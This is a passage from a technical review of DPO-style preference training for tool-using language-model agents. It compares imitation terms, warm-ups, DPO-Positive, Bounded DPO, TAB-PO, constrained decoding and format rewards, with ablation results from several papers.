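At this point, the comparison adds nothing beyond what slightly stronger imitation would do. The two begin to differ when the rejected action is not a random sample, as in Chen and Yuille's own method. Suppose the expert always makes the right call and the rejected action is always the wrong call.

| Action | Reference probability | DPO push, divided by $\beta/2$ | Imitation push, divided by $\lambda$ |
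|---|---|---|---|
| Right call | 0.4 | +1 | +0.6 |
| Wrong call | 0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Malformed call | 0.1 | 0 | −0.1 |

The DPO and imitation updates still point in broadly the same direction, and Chen and Yuille prove that a small step along either moves the policy closer to the expert. DPO mainly acts on the likely mistake, and only the imitation term lowers the logit of the malformed call.

Their settings make the imitation term much stronger than the preference term. With $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.008$, the imitation coefficient is 0.5 and the preference coefficient is 0.004, a ratio of 125. They also divide $\beta$ by the square root of the longer action's length, which raises the ratio to 1,250 for an action of 100 tokens. Even without this division, imitation pushes harder than preference on the right call in the table until the call's probability exceeds 99%.

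The proposition covers only the first step and ignores the fact that tokens share a network's weights, which causes much of the displacement that the imitation term is supposed to prevent. The result therefore shows only that adding imitation does not work against the comparison at the start. The two may conflict later, and the term may not protect every format token.

### Choosing the weight

*Rethinking DPO* criticises the imitation term as hard to tune. It maps the combined loss for a single pair in which the reference gives the preferred output a probability of 0.4 and the rejected one 0.1. With a weight of 0.01 or 0.1, the loss behaves much like plain DPO and can still be low without raising the preferred output's probability. A weight of 1 gives the intended behaviour. With a weight of 10, the imitation term dominates and drives the policy far from the reference.

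The paper also points out that with the common settings $\beta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 1$, the imitation push on the preferred output is at least ten times the DPO push. That is correct when the imitation term is summed over tokens, but Pang and colleagues, who introduced this weight, use an average. For one of their solutions with 200 tokens, the imitation push would be 0.005, a tenth of the initial DPO push. The criticism is still a useful warning that a weight from one paper may not suit another paper's loss.

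The researchers trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model on 1% of a chat dataset for 100 epochs. DPO moved the model far from the reference both with and without the imitation term. With the term, the probability of the preferred replies approached 100% and that of the rejected replies approached 0%, whereas plain DPO lowered both probabilities. So many passes over so little data encourage memorisation, and a normal training run would show a milder effect.

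The imitation term made less difference to the researchers' benchmark results. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, it raised the score from 25.3 to 26.0 for the 0.5-billion-parameter model and from 72.7 to 73.5 for the 7-billion-parameter model. On GSM8K, it lowered the smaller model's score from 27.5 to 26.9. Each figure comes from a single training run, so differences of this size may be due to chance. The term did not reproduce the 11-point gain that Pang and colleagues found on GSM8K with a much larger model and a different set of pairs.

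### Copying flaws in the preferred trajectory

The imitation term raises the probability of every action in the preferred trajectory, mistakes included, even if that trajectory is only the better of two flawed ones. If the earlier ScienceWorld run with a badly formatted final command is the preferred one, for example, DPO also raises the probability of that command, but this effect weakens as the margin grows and may partly cancel if the rejected run contains a similar error. The imitation term's effect on the command does not weaken with the margin, and no rejected action offsets it.

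Imitation can damage a format the model has already learned. Suppose 5% of the actions in the preferred trajectories lack a closing bracket, in places the model cannot predict. The imitation loss is lowest when the model leaves out the bracket at the same rate. A model that closed its brackets 99% of the time after the warm-up would therefore drift towards 95%.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues found a related problem when they trained models by imitation alone. Some of their merged steps put several tool calls between one pair of tags, although the agent normally makes one call at a time. Agents trained with the more aggressive kind of merging reached the 128-round limit two to three times as often as those trained with the stricter kind. Rewriting the merged reasoning as one coherent passage removed most of the difference, so the unusual calls were probably not the only cause.

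Selecting the preferred runs carefully reduces the risk. Tajwar and colleagues use a second model or a program to remove runs that the environment has wrongly marked as successful. Format errors are easier to check for, because the harness already detects which actions failed to parse. An engineer can exclude those actions' tokens from the imitation sum but leave the actions in the history, so that the model still learns to recover from them.

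## Experiments that remove or vary the imitation part

A clean test of imitation would compare four copies of the same model trained on the same preference pairs, and count parse failures separately from wrong decisions. One copy would have a warm-up and an imitation term, one only the warm-up, one only the term, and one neither. No published study of agents appears to do all of this. Chen and Yuille come closest with Agentic-DPO, where they report what happens when they leave out the warm-up or the term.

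### How Agentic-DPO builds its pairs

The method needs only recorded expert trajectories, and training never runs the environment.

1. Train the model to imitate the expert's actions, written in several formats, and freeze a copy as the reference policy.
2. Take enough states from the expert trajectories for one round of training. In each state, let the current model propose four next actions.
3. Discard proposals that do not parse. Also discard those that match the expert's decision, meaning the same tool with the same arguments, whatever their order.
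4. Of the remaining proposals, use the one the model finds most probable as the rejected action. If none remain, skip the state for this round.
5. Write the expert's action and the rejected action in one randomly chosen format. Update the model with the DPO loss plus the imitation term.
6. After a fixed number of updates, return to step 2 with the new model. Chen and Yuille use five rounds.

Since nobody executes the proposed action, the method has to treat any decision other than the expert's as worse. If the shop also had a tool for finding customers by e-mail address, proposing it would count as a mistake, even if it led to Yusuf Rossi's account just as quickly.

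On a customer-service benchmark, an Agentic-DPO update takes 1.6 times as long as an imitation update, compared with 13.6 times for group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). GRPO is a reinforcement learning method in which the model attempts each task several times and training favours the attempts that score above the group's average. With a 9-billion-parameter model, Agentic-DPO solved 41.4% of the benchmark's tasks, GRPO 40.0% and imitation alone 21.7%. DPO on whole trajectories, in the style of ETO, solved 20.9%, with a standard deviation of 11.8 points between seeds.

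Step 3 keeps malformed output out of the pairs, so only the warm-up and the imitation term can teach the format directly. The experiments therefore show how much this method depends on imitation, but not whether comparison could have taught the format if the pairs had included malformed examples.

### One decision in several formats

In two of the four formats that Chen and Yuille use, the tools have new names. For example, `find_user_id_by_name_zip` becomes `lookup_customer_by_name_zip`. For a web agent, `CLICK`, `TYPE` and `SELECT` become `tap`, `input_text` and `pick_option`.

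They also rewrite some histories by inserting a wrong call, and the error it returns, before an expert action. In their example, a failed `get_product` call comes before the expert's `get_order`. The inserted call always uses a tool that exists in the task. The model learns to choose the right action after an error.

The ablation experiment removes one component at a time and uses StableToolBench, a benchmark of tool calls. The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over three seeds. The altered tasks require the same decisions as the originals, but with changes such as renamed tools, reordered arguments or irrelevant extra tools.

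| Training | Qwen3.5-2B, original | Qwen3.5-2B, altered | Gemma3-4B, original | Gemma3-4B, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, one format | 57.1 | 52.3 | 65.4 | 50.1 |
| Imitation, several formats | 83.4 | 81.1 | 72.4 | 70.1 |
| Full Agentic-DPO | 90.9 | 85.5 | 76.5 | 72.8 |
| Without the warm-up | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Without the imitation term | 72.5 | 68.2 | 62.5 | 58.1 |
| Without alternative call formats | 88.5 | 75.3 | 75.8 | 61.2 |
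| Without inserted mistakes | 89.2 | 78.5 | 76.1 | 65.3 |
| Without either kind of rewriting | 88.0 | 76.6 | 74.4 | 64.0 |

When the model also goes through the preference stage, removing one or both kinds of rewriting lowers accuracy by at most 3 points on the original tasks, but by 7 to 12 points on the altered tasks. This fits the idea that a model trained on one format partly learns the format's surface details instead of how to make the decision.

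With imitation alone, however, rewriting raises the smaller model's accuracy from 57.1% to 83.4% even on the original tasks. Adding the preference stage instead, without rewriting, raises it to 88.0%. Either addition brings most of the improvement over plain imitation, and combining them adds only a little more. This may be because both give the model more varied practice on the same demonstrations.

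The original tasks are a safer basis for comparison than the altered ones, where the reported figures don't match. For imitation in several formats, the main results give 81.1% on altered tasks with the Qwen model, but a breakdown by type of alteration averages about 61%, supposedly at the same level of difficulty. Results in that breakdown also vary widely between seeds, with standard deviations above 20 points.

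### Without the warm-up

Without the warm-up, both models scored 0.0% in every seed. Chen and Yuille report that the parser rejected every output from both models. Unlike most results in the literature, this one therefore concerns format rather than choice of action.

The reason for this result is unclear. Qwen3.5-2B scored 45.2% before any training, so it could already write readable actions in at least that share of cases. It therefore lost a format it partly had, rather than failing to learn a new one, as might happen with a purely comparative loss. This happened even though the experiment removed only the warm-up and apparently kept the imitation term at its usual weight of 0.5.

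Chen and Yuille say that the model's proposals drift away from the format before the preference signal can take effect. This is hard to reconcile with their algorithm, which skips every state, creates no pairs and makes no updates if no proposal parses. The model should then keep its original score. Perhaps the early rounds produced some pairs, and training on them lowered the score. Or perhaps the untrained model's 45.2% came from a prompt that suited it better. We can't tell from the accuracy figures which explanation is right.

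The result is strong evidence that this recipe needs a warm-up, but it does not establish a general rule. Pang and colleagues found that a warm-up added nothing once the loss contained the imitation term, and the SafeBranch agent did almost as well without one. Both experiments started with models that could already follow instructions about output.

### Without the imitation term

With the warm-up but without the imitation term, accuracy was 72.5% for Qwen and 62.5% for Gemma, 18.4 and 14.0 points below the full method. Imitation training in several formats, without preference training, gives 83.4% and 72.4%. Preference training without the term therefore left the models about 10 points worse than if training had stopped after such a warm-up. With the term, preference training improved them by 7.5 and 4.1 points.

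Chen and Yuille report these falls in accuracy without a parse rate, and they count both a call to the wrong tool and a call with a missing brace as failures. The altered tasks do not help to separate the two. Accuracy on them is about 4 points lower than on the original tasks, a gap similar to the full method's, and either worse decisions or worse syntax could produce that pattern.

The method's very small $\beta$ may also exaggerate the need for the imitation term. For an action of 100 tokens, the effective $\beta$ is 0.0008, and the weight on a pair falls from 0.5 to 0.1 only when the two log-ratios differ by about 2,700, compared with 22 at the usual $\beta$ of 0.1. The preference loss therefore keeps driving the log-ratios apart almost indefinitely. Its gradient is tiny, but common optimisers rescale gradients, so without the much larger imitation term it can still change the model's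 parameters substantially.

Liu, Liu and Cohan saw chat models deteriorate at a $\beta$ of 0.005, and a test on single replies suggests that low $\beta$ also harms format. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) compares DPO with GRPO at $\beta$ values of 0, 0.1, 0.5 and 1, and measures how often the output has the correct format on unfamiliar inputs. DPO failed at low $\beta$, while GRPO kept a success rate of 100% even at zero. Very large values of $\beta$ could also make the model worse at following the structure, possibly because they keep it too close to the starting model. When $\beta$ is zero, the standard DPO loss has no gradient and the model learns nothing, so a failure at that setting may just be the starting model's own.

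A fairer test of the imitation term would therefore raise $\beta$ when removing it. It would also include a run that continues imitation after the warm-up, without the comparison, to check how much of the full method's gain comes from the extra imitation.

### Whole trajectories without the term

*Sequent-Prover* (Ganguly, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents that write logic programs, includes such a run. The agent translates a question into a formal language called SMT-LIB and sends the program to Z3, a solver that checks whether a set of statements can all be true at once. The agent reads the result, corrects its program if necessary, and finishes with an answer. If the program has a missing bracket, an undeclared symbol or a type error, Z3 returns an error message.

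Ganguly and colleagues take their training data from a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4 Flash. They accept a trajectory if it ends with the right answer and includes at least one meaningful program that the solver could run. They first train models of 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters to imitate the accepted trajectories, then apply DPO to whole trajectories, pairing accepted ones with rejected or weakly supported ones for the same problem. They use the standard DPO loss with $\beta = 0.1$ and the imitation-trained model as the reference, and do not describe an imitation term.

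The table shows how many solver calls returned an error. The last two columns give estimates of failed calls per attempt, based on the total number of calls.

| Model | Untrained | After imitation | After DPO | Failed calls per attempt, after imitation | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 41.3% | 19.1% | 19.0% | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| 9B | 26.0% | 13.9% | 14.4% | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| 27B | 16.9% | 5.8% | 5.5% | 0.11 | 0.09 |

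There is no sign that preference training damaged the syntax. Imitation cut the error rate by about half or more, and DPO left it almost unchanged. Because the agents also made fewer calls after DPO, failed calls per attempt fell slightly. Meanwhile, the share of problems that the smallest model solved in all four attempts rose from 89.2% to 91.7%.

This is useful evidence because a single model, separate from the one being trained, writes both outputs in each pair. Pang and colleagues had left open whether the imitation term is necessary when outputs come from another source. Here, an agent with a solid warm-up worked without the term. The low learning rate, one-sixth of that used for imitation, probably helped.

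DPO provided little training signal to lower the error rate further, even though malformed trajectories were among the rejected ones. An accepted trajectory needs only one good program and can contain failed calls before it, so errors occur in both accepted and rejected trajectories.

Ganguly and colleagues also replaced the DPO stage of the 4-billion-parameter model with more imitation training, using the same amount of computation. On five hard benchmarks, average accuracy was 58.5% after the original imitation training, 59.1% after continued imitation and 60.3% after DPO. The share of problems solved in all four attempts was 40.9%, 44.0% and 43.9%, respectively, so most of the gain in reliability did not require preference comparisons.

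The study does not skip the warm-up or add the imitation term to DPO. Its error rate covers the program inside a tool call but not the call's outer tags. If the agent writes no recognisable call, the harness treats its text as a final answer, so damaged tags would lower accuracy. Accuracy rose, so widespread damage to the tags is unlikely.

### Agents that start from a chat model

*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) also skips the warm-up. It starts with four publicly available models of 7 to 14 billion parameters that their developers had already trained to follow instructions. The models work on ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks in which a second language model simulates the tools. Each action names a tool and gives its input as JSON, and the phrase "Final Answer" ends the run.

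Plaut collected trajectories from 27 models and paired those whose safety or helpfulness scores differed by at least 2 on a scale from 0 to 3. Plaut then trained the models on these pairs with plain trajectory DPO at $\beta$ values of 0.05 and 0.1. Some models went through two rounds, first for safety and then for helpfulness, with the model from the first round as the reference for the second. The loss excluded the simulated tools' replies, and training updated only a small set of added weights (LoRA).

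The main finding is that 84% of the gain in safety survived later training on helpfulness. Training on helpfulness after safety also still raised helpfulness, which bears on format because agents that could no longer write a readable action would complete very little. The four models had scored between 1.81 and 2.69 for helpfulness before training, so they could already use the format.

But the scores would not show a moderate loss of format. The harness re-prompts an agent up to five times when it gives no action, which hides occasional failures. An agent that still gives none stops without having done anything, which usually earns the highest safety score, so some parse failures could look like caution.

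In one published trajectory, a Qwen model that had undergone safety training received an incomplete request to change a patient's medication. It wrote a valid call to look up the patient's details, but in the same output it also wrote "Final Answer" and asked the user for the dose. The format keeps tool calls and final answers separate, and the harness ended the run without making the call. The trajectory still received 3 for safety and 2 for helpfulness.

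The experiment suggests that a competent chat model can go through two rounds of trajectory DPO without a separate warm-up or imitation term and remain usable. Plaut reports scores for safety and helpfulness but not how many outputs failed to parse, so the experiment does not show that the model's format is as reliable as before.

*Stability of Preference Alignment for Multi-Turn Control with LLM Policies*, a 2025 workshop paper, reports a more pessimistic result. It tests several preference methods on grid navigation and a shared-control racing task. DPO and a related method, contrastive preference optimisation, risked making the policy worse when they lacked valid rejected examples. They also had trouble recovering behaviour that has several equally acceptable forms. This supports choosing rejected examples carefully, as Agentic-DPO does.

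The same study found that adding an imitation term to GRPO improved robustness in some multi-turn settings. It did not add the term to DPO. GRPO already trains on the model's own fresh outputs, so the result is weak evidence of how much DPO would gain.

### Single replies: a requirement the model rarely meets

The largest difference between comparison and imitation appears in an experiment on single sentences. In *Compositional Bias Control in Large Language Models*, Mahesh (2025) asks a model to complete "The [occupation] was" in 8 to 15 words. The completion must include at least one word from each of two ten-word lists, one with words such as "ambitious" and "confident" and the other with words such as "caring" and "loyal". The prompt does not mention the lists, so the model can learn the requirement only from training.

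Starting from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Mahesh trained one version to imitate 750 sentences that met the requirement and another with DPO on 750 pairs. A preferred output might describe someone as "ambitious and caring", while the rejected one used words from only one list. After training, 99.87% of the imitation version's completions met the requirement, compared with 4.51% of the DPO version's.

A reward can be high for sentences with both kinds of word and low for all others, and the ideal optimum of the DPO objective would then favour the right sentences. Mahesh's conclusion that preferences cannot teach a rule requiring two things at once, because they express a ranking, is therefore too strong. The experiment shows that this training run did not reach that optimum.

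The kinds of error suggest why. After DPO, 29% of completions had words from only one list and 66% had none from either. The training pairs contrasted balanced sentences with unbalanced ones, so they did little to train the model away from sentences with no listed words, which were probably the most common kind at the start. Three larger models that Mahesh tested without training used at least one listed word in only 13% to 20% of completions, and almost never used words from both lists. The untrained 8B model was not among them, so 4.51% could even be an improvement.

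The two setups also differed in more than the loss. The imitation examples came from 18 sentence templates, which are easy to copy, and the learning rate for imitation was four times as high. No run imitated the preferred responses in the DPO pairs, and none combined DPO with a warm-up or an imitation term. The requirement concerns word choice rather than syntax. Still, it resembles an unlearned format in that the model must produce something it would rarely write by itself, and imitation taught this far more easily than DPO did.

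### Single replies: one format repaired, another lost

In *CantoneseLLM v2*, Cheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) measured format separately from answers and found mixed results. They adapted two Qwen3 models, with 8 and 30 billion parameters, to reason and reply in Cantonese. The models were meant to write their reasoning in a tagged block and then answer.

In this case, imitation caused the damage. A quarter of the smaller model's training examples had an empty reasoning block, to teach it to answer without reasoning as well. After imitation, it left out the reasoning in 64.5% of outputs. The larger model usually reasoned, but it often got stuck repeating expressions of doubt. On multiple-choice benchmarks, 24.4% of its outputs never closed the reasoning block.

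Cheng and colleagues then ran DPO for one pass through the data, with $\beta = 0.1$ and the weight of the imitation term set to zero. They sampled both outputs in each pair from the model itself, and another language model scored them. In 88.1% of the smaller model's pairs, one output contained reasoning and the other did not.

The comparison repaired the reasoning block. Before DPO, the smaller model left the block empty in six of eight test prompts, and afterwards it filled it in all eight. Eight prompts is very few, but the model's average benchmark score also rose from 49.0 to 59.2, with gains in every category. For the larger model, the share of unclosed blocks fell from 24.4% to 11.6%. Only 1.3% of its pairs differed in whether they had a reasoning block, so the improvement must have come from other differences. Perhaps outputs that repeated themselves received low scores and became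 the rejected examples.

The training logs also show no likelihood displacement, even without an imitation term. The implicit reward of the preferred outputs was well above zero in both runs.

Adherence to another format fell sharply. The benchmark's instructions are to answer with only the letter of the chosen option. The share of answers that did so was 99% before imitation, 70% after it and 10% after DPO. On questions about Hong Kong law, the larger model's score fell from 89.3 to 77.4 because the grading program checks for a letter at the start of each answer, and 29 of the model's 84 answers did not start with one.

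The cause was how Cheng and colleagues chose the pairs. The preferred output had to have a longer final answer than the rejected one, and following format instructions did not count in an output's favour. The model that scored the outputs was not given the system message, where such instructions often appear. The trained model learned from DPO to prefer long answers, and it gave them even where a single letter was required.

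An imitation term on these pairs would hardly have helped. It would have raised the probability of the same long answers, and with a large weight it could have made bare-letter answers even rarer. The study has no run with the term, and every model was first trained by imitation, so it cannot separate the effect of that warm-up from the effect of the term. But it does show that DPO can restore a format when the pairs contrast good and bad examples of it.

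## Other ways to protect the format

The Cantonese models recovered their reasoning block because their preference pairs happened to favour outputs that used it well. Engineers can also build such pairs on purpose. Other remedies change the loss, block malformed text during generation, or reward valid output during online training, and some of these are imitation in another form.

### Pairs that differ only in format

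The developers of Ling, a family of language models from the company Ant Group, found during preference training that their model did not follow formatting instructions well. Part of that training already included an imitation term with a weight of 0.05. They then added a DPO phase for format alone, which *Every FLOP Counts* describes. The two outputs in each pair contain identical reasoning and differ only in formatting, and the loss leaves out everything except the format-specific parts. If $F_w$ and $F_l$ are the format-specific tokens of the two outputs, and $\rho_k$ is the log-ratio of token $k$, the margin is

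$$m_\theta = \beta\Big[\sum_{k \in F_w}\rho_k - \sum_{k \in F_l}\rho_k\Big].$$

The mask is needed because identical text cancels in the DPO loss only up to the first difference between the outputs. Suppose both outputs contain the same reasoning and the same call to `get_order`, but the rejected one lacks the closing tag after the reasoning. Plain DPO would raise the probability of `get_order` after the tag and lower it where the tag is missing, although the call is right in both cases. The mask limits the loss to the tag and the format tokens that appear in its place. Llama 3's developers instead masked out the format tokens, which makes sense for pairs that differ in content.

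The table gives scores on seven benchmarks that require answers in a specific format.

| Benchmark | Imitation | After DPO | After the format phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGIEval | 64.8 | 65.8 | 67.7 |
| CMATH | 94.7 | 95.3 | 95.6 |
| MATH | 79.0 | 80.2 | 80.6 |
| CN Middle School 24 | 59.4 | 70.3 | 73.3 |
| GaoKao | 51.7 | 57.1 | 63.7 |
| OlympiadBench | 44.3 | 43.4 | 44.9 |
| Minerva Math | 40.8 | 40.1 | 41.2 |

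The format phase raised all seven scores. The largest gain was on GaoKao, where the percentages fit a test of 91 questions, so the model would have answered only six more correctly. The developers attribute the gains to fewer formatting errors, which is plausible because the loss excluded the reasoning, but they don't report an error rate. The phase came after imitation and ordinary DPO, so it repaired a format the model already mostly knew.

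*Metis-SPECS* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses similar pairs to teach a format at an earlier stage. Its 7-billion-parameter model reads images as well as text, and must put its reasoning and its answer between separate pairs of tags. In about 9,000 pairs, both outputs reach the right answer, but the rejected one has damaged formatting. For example, it may have no tags, or the word "Answer:" in place of the opening answer tag. The loss has no mask, and the reasoning can differ between the two outputs, so training also affects the reasoning.

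In a preliminary experiment, Chen, Shi and colleagues compared imitation, DPO, and DPO with an imitation term on equal amounts of data. Imitation learned the training format fastest. DPO was slower at first but did better when the test required a different format. Imitation may teach a model to write one format whatever the prompt asks for. Chen and Yuille reduce this problem by writing each decision in several formats. The imitation term helped even though malformed text was always on the rejected side. DPO with the term gave the best overall balance between the two tests, and Chen, Shi and colleagues chose it for their method.

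### Keeping the preferred output likely

Pairs of well-formed outputs need a different kind of protection, since DPO can make both outputs less likely. DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, subtracts a penalty from the margin whenever the preferred output becomes less likely than it was under the reference:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPOP}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(m_\theta - \kappa\beta \max(0, -\rho_\theta(x,y_w))\big)\Big].$$

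In the earlier example, the preferred output's log-probability fell by 10 and the rejected one's by 40, and the DPO loss dropped from 0.69 to 0.05. With $\kappa = 5$, the penalty is 5 and the loss rises to 2.13 instead. While the penalty is active, the loss pushes the preferred output up $1 + \kappa = 6$ times as strongly as it pushes the rejected one down. The extra push is in the same direction as imitation, so DPO-Positive in effect adds an imitation term that switches on when the preferred output loses probability.

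*Rethinking DPO* objects that the loss can still approach zero without the preferred output becoming more probable. In the example, if the rejected output's log-probability falls by 90 instead of 40, the loss returns to 0.05, even though the preferred output's log-probability has still fallen by 10.

The same paper proposes Bounded DPO, which limits how much the model can gain by lowering the rejected output. It replaces the rejected output's probability under the trained policy with a mixture, a share $\alpha$ from the trained policy and the rest from the reference. In terms of log-ratios, the loss is

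$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BDPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\beta\big[\rho_\theta(x,y_w) - \log\big(\alpha e^{\rho_\theta(x,y_l)} + 1 - \alpha\big)\big]\Big)\Big].$$

The inner logarithm cannot fall below $\log(1-\alpha)$, however unlikely the rejected output becomes, so with $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$, suppressing the rejected output can add at most 0.07 to the margin. In the example, the loss rises from 0.69 to 1.26.

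This also gives a lower bound on the preferred output's probability. The margin starts at zero, so if the loss on a pair never rises above its starting value, the margin never falls below zero and $\rho_\theta(x,y_w) \geq \log(1-\alpha)$. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the preferred output keeps at least half of its original probability. The proof covers a single pair, but in a real dataset the loss on one pair can rise while the average falls.

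The table adds both methods to the paper's comparison of DPO with and without the imitation term on Qwen2.5 models.

| Test and model | DPO | DPO with imitation term | DPO-Positive | Bounded DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval, 0.5B | 25.3 | 26.0 | 26.5 | 27.2 |
| IFEval, 7B | 72.7 | 73.5 | 72.5 | 74.3 |
| GSM8K, 0.5B | 27.5 | 26.9 | 29.0 | 30.0 |

Bounded DPO scores highest in each row, but each score again comes from a single training run, and the researchers found that $\alpha = 0.5$ worked best on these same benchmarks. IFEval has 541 prompts, so one point is only five or six prompts.

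Both methods depend on the total log-probability of an output, so damage to the format can go unpenalised. If a closing bracket's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.5 while the rest of the trajectory gains more log-probability than the bracket loses, the total rises and DPO-Positive applies no penalty. The bound in Bounded DPO is also too loose for a long run. It allows a trajectory's log-probability to fall by 0.69, and in the earlier calculation a fall of 0.6 nearly halved the share of runs without parse failures.

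On long trajectories, Bounded DPO also soon becomes close to imitation. Once the rejected trajectory's log-probability has dropped by 5, the downward push on it is less than 1% of the upward push on the preferred one. Over a thousand tokens, that drop averages only 0.005 per token.

### TAB-PO: imitation of uncertain tokens only

TAB-PO, a method from Fodeh and colleagues, works at the level of single tokens. It trains models to extract information from text as JSON records. In SciERC, a dataset of scientific texts, a record lists the technical terms, the relations between them, and which mentions refer to the same thing.

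The two outputs in each of their pairs are nearly identical. The preferred output is the correct record, and the rejected one is still valid JSON but contains a small error. For example, given the sentence "GraphParser improves parsing", the preferred output labels "parsing" as a task, while the rejected one might label it as a method. Other errors are a missing record, an unsupported extra record or a wrong link. About 60% of the pairs come from mistakes the imitation-trained model made on held-out data, and the rest come from ambiguities experts had identified.

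In SciERC, only about 13% of the output tokens determine whether the content is correct. Much of the update therefore goes to braces and field names unrelated to the error. Fodeh and colleagues call this gradient dilution.

The other problem is token erosion, which is likelihood displacement at a single important token. Suppose the probability of the correct label falls from 0.4 to 0.2, which lowers its log-probability by 0.69. If the log-probabilities of the other tokens in the preferred output rise by 0.5 in total and that of the rejected output falls by 3, the difference between the two log-ratios still grows by 2.8.

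TAB-PO adds a barrier that applies only to preferred tokens whose probability is below a threshold $\tau$. Let $p_k$ be the current probability of preferred token $k$, and let $g_k$ be 1 if $p_k < \tau$ and 0 otherwise. The loss for one pair is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TAB-PO}} = -\log \sigma(m_\theta) + \lambda\,\frac{\sum_k g_k\,(-\log p_k)}{\max\big(1, \sum_k g_k\big)}.$$

The second part is an imitation term with a filter. It averages over only the uncertain tokens, which gives each of them much more weight. With the paper's $\lambda = 0.5$ and ten uncertain tokens in an output of 500, each uncertain token has a coefficient of 0.05, compared with 0.001 if the term covered all 500 tokens. The barrier also acts on uncertain tokens before the first difference, where DPO has no direct effect.

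The table shows F1 scores on SciERC for relations and coreference (which mentions refer to the same thing), averaged over three seeds. F1 ranges from 0 to 100 and penalises both missed and spurious items.

| Model | Imitation | DPO | DPO-Positive | TAB-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 22.5 / 9.7 | 25.2 / 12.1 | 27.0 / 13.1 | 38.3 / 24.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 38.7 / 27.1 | 39.6 / 31.0 | 39.8 / 28.5 | 46.7 / 35.1 |
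| Qwen2.5 7B | 40.6 / 31.3 | 40.4 / 31.6 | 42.8 / 35.7 | 48.9 / 41.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.6 / 40.2 | 51.1 / 40.6 | 51.0 / 41.1 | 56.6 / 46.2 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 51.1 / 42.3 | 49.8 / 43.4 | 51.8 / 46.5 | 55.1 / 53.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 53.3 / 49.6 | 54.5 / 50.6 | 52.8 / 48.4 | 58.7 / 60.8 |

TAB-PO improves on the imitation-trained model by 4 to 16 points in every case. Plain DPO stays close to that model, and DPO-Positive beats DPO in eight of the twelve comparisons, mostly by small amounts. No run uses an ordinary imitation term on every token, and none simply continues imitation training. TAB-PO's gain may therefore come from the filter or just from more imitation.

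Lowering the threshold $\tau$ from 0.87 to 0.25 cut the 3-billion-parameter model's coreference score from 35.1 to 23.7, well below plain DPO's 31.0. This is odd, because a weaker barrier should behave more like plain DPO. However, the term averages over the selected tokens, so a low threshold puts its full weight on the few tokens to which the model assigns the lowest probability, and some of these may be noise in the annotations. This could be dangerous for an agent, because if a preferred trajectory contains an unpredictable formatting error, the barrier would strongly raise the probability of that error's tokens.

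Fodeh and colleagues give no parse rates, so their results mainly concern content. The barrier was most active on labels and other content, and less active on JSON punctuation. A threshold of 0.87 is too low to protect syntax. If an action had 30 format tokens, each with probability 0.9, it would parse only 4% of the time, but none of those tokens would activate the barrier. A separate, much higher threshold for format tokens might fix this, but in their experiments they used one threshold for all tokens.

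The missing parse rates matter most for IPO, a comparison loss that fits the margin to a target value. On a second task, labelling messages between patients and their doctors, IPO cut the 70-billion-parameter model's score for the main labels from 83.7 to 8.5. A parse rate would show whether that model could still write JSON.

### Constrained decoding

One can also leave the training alone and prevent malformed output at the moment of writing. In constrained decoding, a program tracks what the model has written so far and works out which next tokens a grammar allows. It sets the probability of all other tokens to zero and rescales the rest. If $Z_k$ is the total probability of the allowed tokens at position $k$, each of them now has probability

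$$\frac{\pi_\theta(v_k \mid c_k)}{Z_k}.$$

In JSON, for example, only a colon may follow a field name. If the model finishes the action before it runs out of tokens, the action always matches the grammar.

Masking invalid actions removes much of the freedom that the DPO loss leaves. The three policies with the same DPO loss in an earlier example differed only in how often they wrote invalid actions. Among valid actions, all three made the right call about 64% of the time, so they behave alike once invalid actions are excluded. Masking one token at a time gives exactly this result only if invalid continuations are equally likely after the right and the wrong tool name.

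In *Constrained Decoding*, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) prove that the mask cannot lower accuracy if the grammar allows the correct answer and the prompt, reasoning and expected format stay the same. The mask divides the probability of that answer by the product of the $Z_k$ along its path, which is at most 1, so the probability cannot fall. In one experiment, a second model extracted the final answer from a first model's free reasoning. With the reasoning held fixed, constraints raised accuracy by 2.8 to 5.8 points for six models. Nguyen and colleagues attribute most of the losses in earlier studies to comparisons that also changed the prompt or the format.

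*Repair, Not Improvement* (2026) cites an estimate that, in practice, asking for JSON lowers scores by about 3.9 points on average, and that enforcing JSON during decoding lowers them by another 1.6. It also describes how the proof's main assumption can fail. If the grammar requires one of ten tool names, the model must name a tool even when none fits.

In *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025), constraints raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy in choosing tools from 49.5% to 78.1% on one benchmark. On another, they lowered a 3-billion-parameter model's reliability score from 83.6% to 60.9%, probably because the model called tools when none was appropriate. The allowed list included an option for no tool, so adding that option does not always prevent such calls.

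Small details of the grammar also matter. Hamilton and Mimno (2025), in *Lost in Space*, asked Llama 3.1 8B to rate the similarity of two words from 1 to 5. The model chose a different number depending on whether the allowed digits had a leading space. Allowing the space improved performance for three of the four model families they tested.

A mask cannot correct the model's decision. *Brief Is Better* (2026) reports that constraints stop a model from inventing function names but not from choosing the wrong existing function. An ordinary grammar also cannot make a model stop reasoning, because it allows any text inside a reasoning block. Constrained decoding would therefore not have fixed the Cantonese model that got stuck repeating its doubts.

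### Rewards for valid format

Unlike DPO on recorded pairs, online reinforcement learning trains on the model's current outputs, so a program can check the format of each one and include it in the reward. In the reinforcement learning that follows their DPO stage, Chen, Shi and colleagues give a reward of 0.5 for the right structure and 1 for the right answer. *MATCH* (2026) gives format a small weight so that the reward depends mostly on whether the tool call is correct. In *SynPlanResearch-R1* (2026), a program immediately stops and penalises a malformed attempt.

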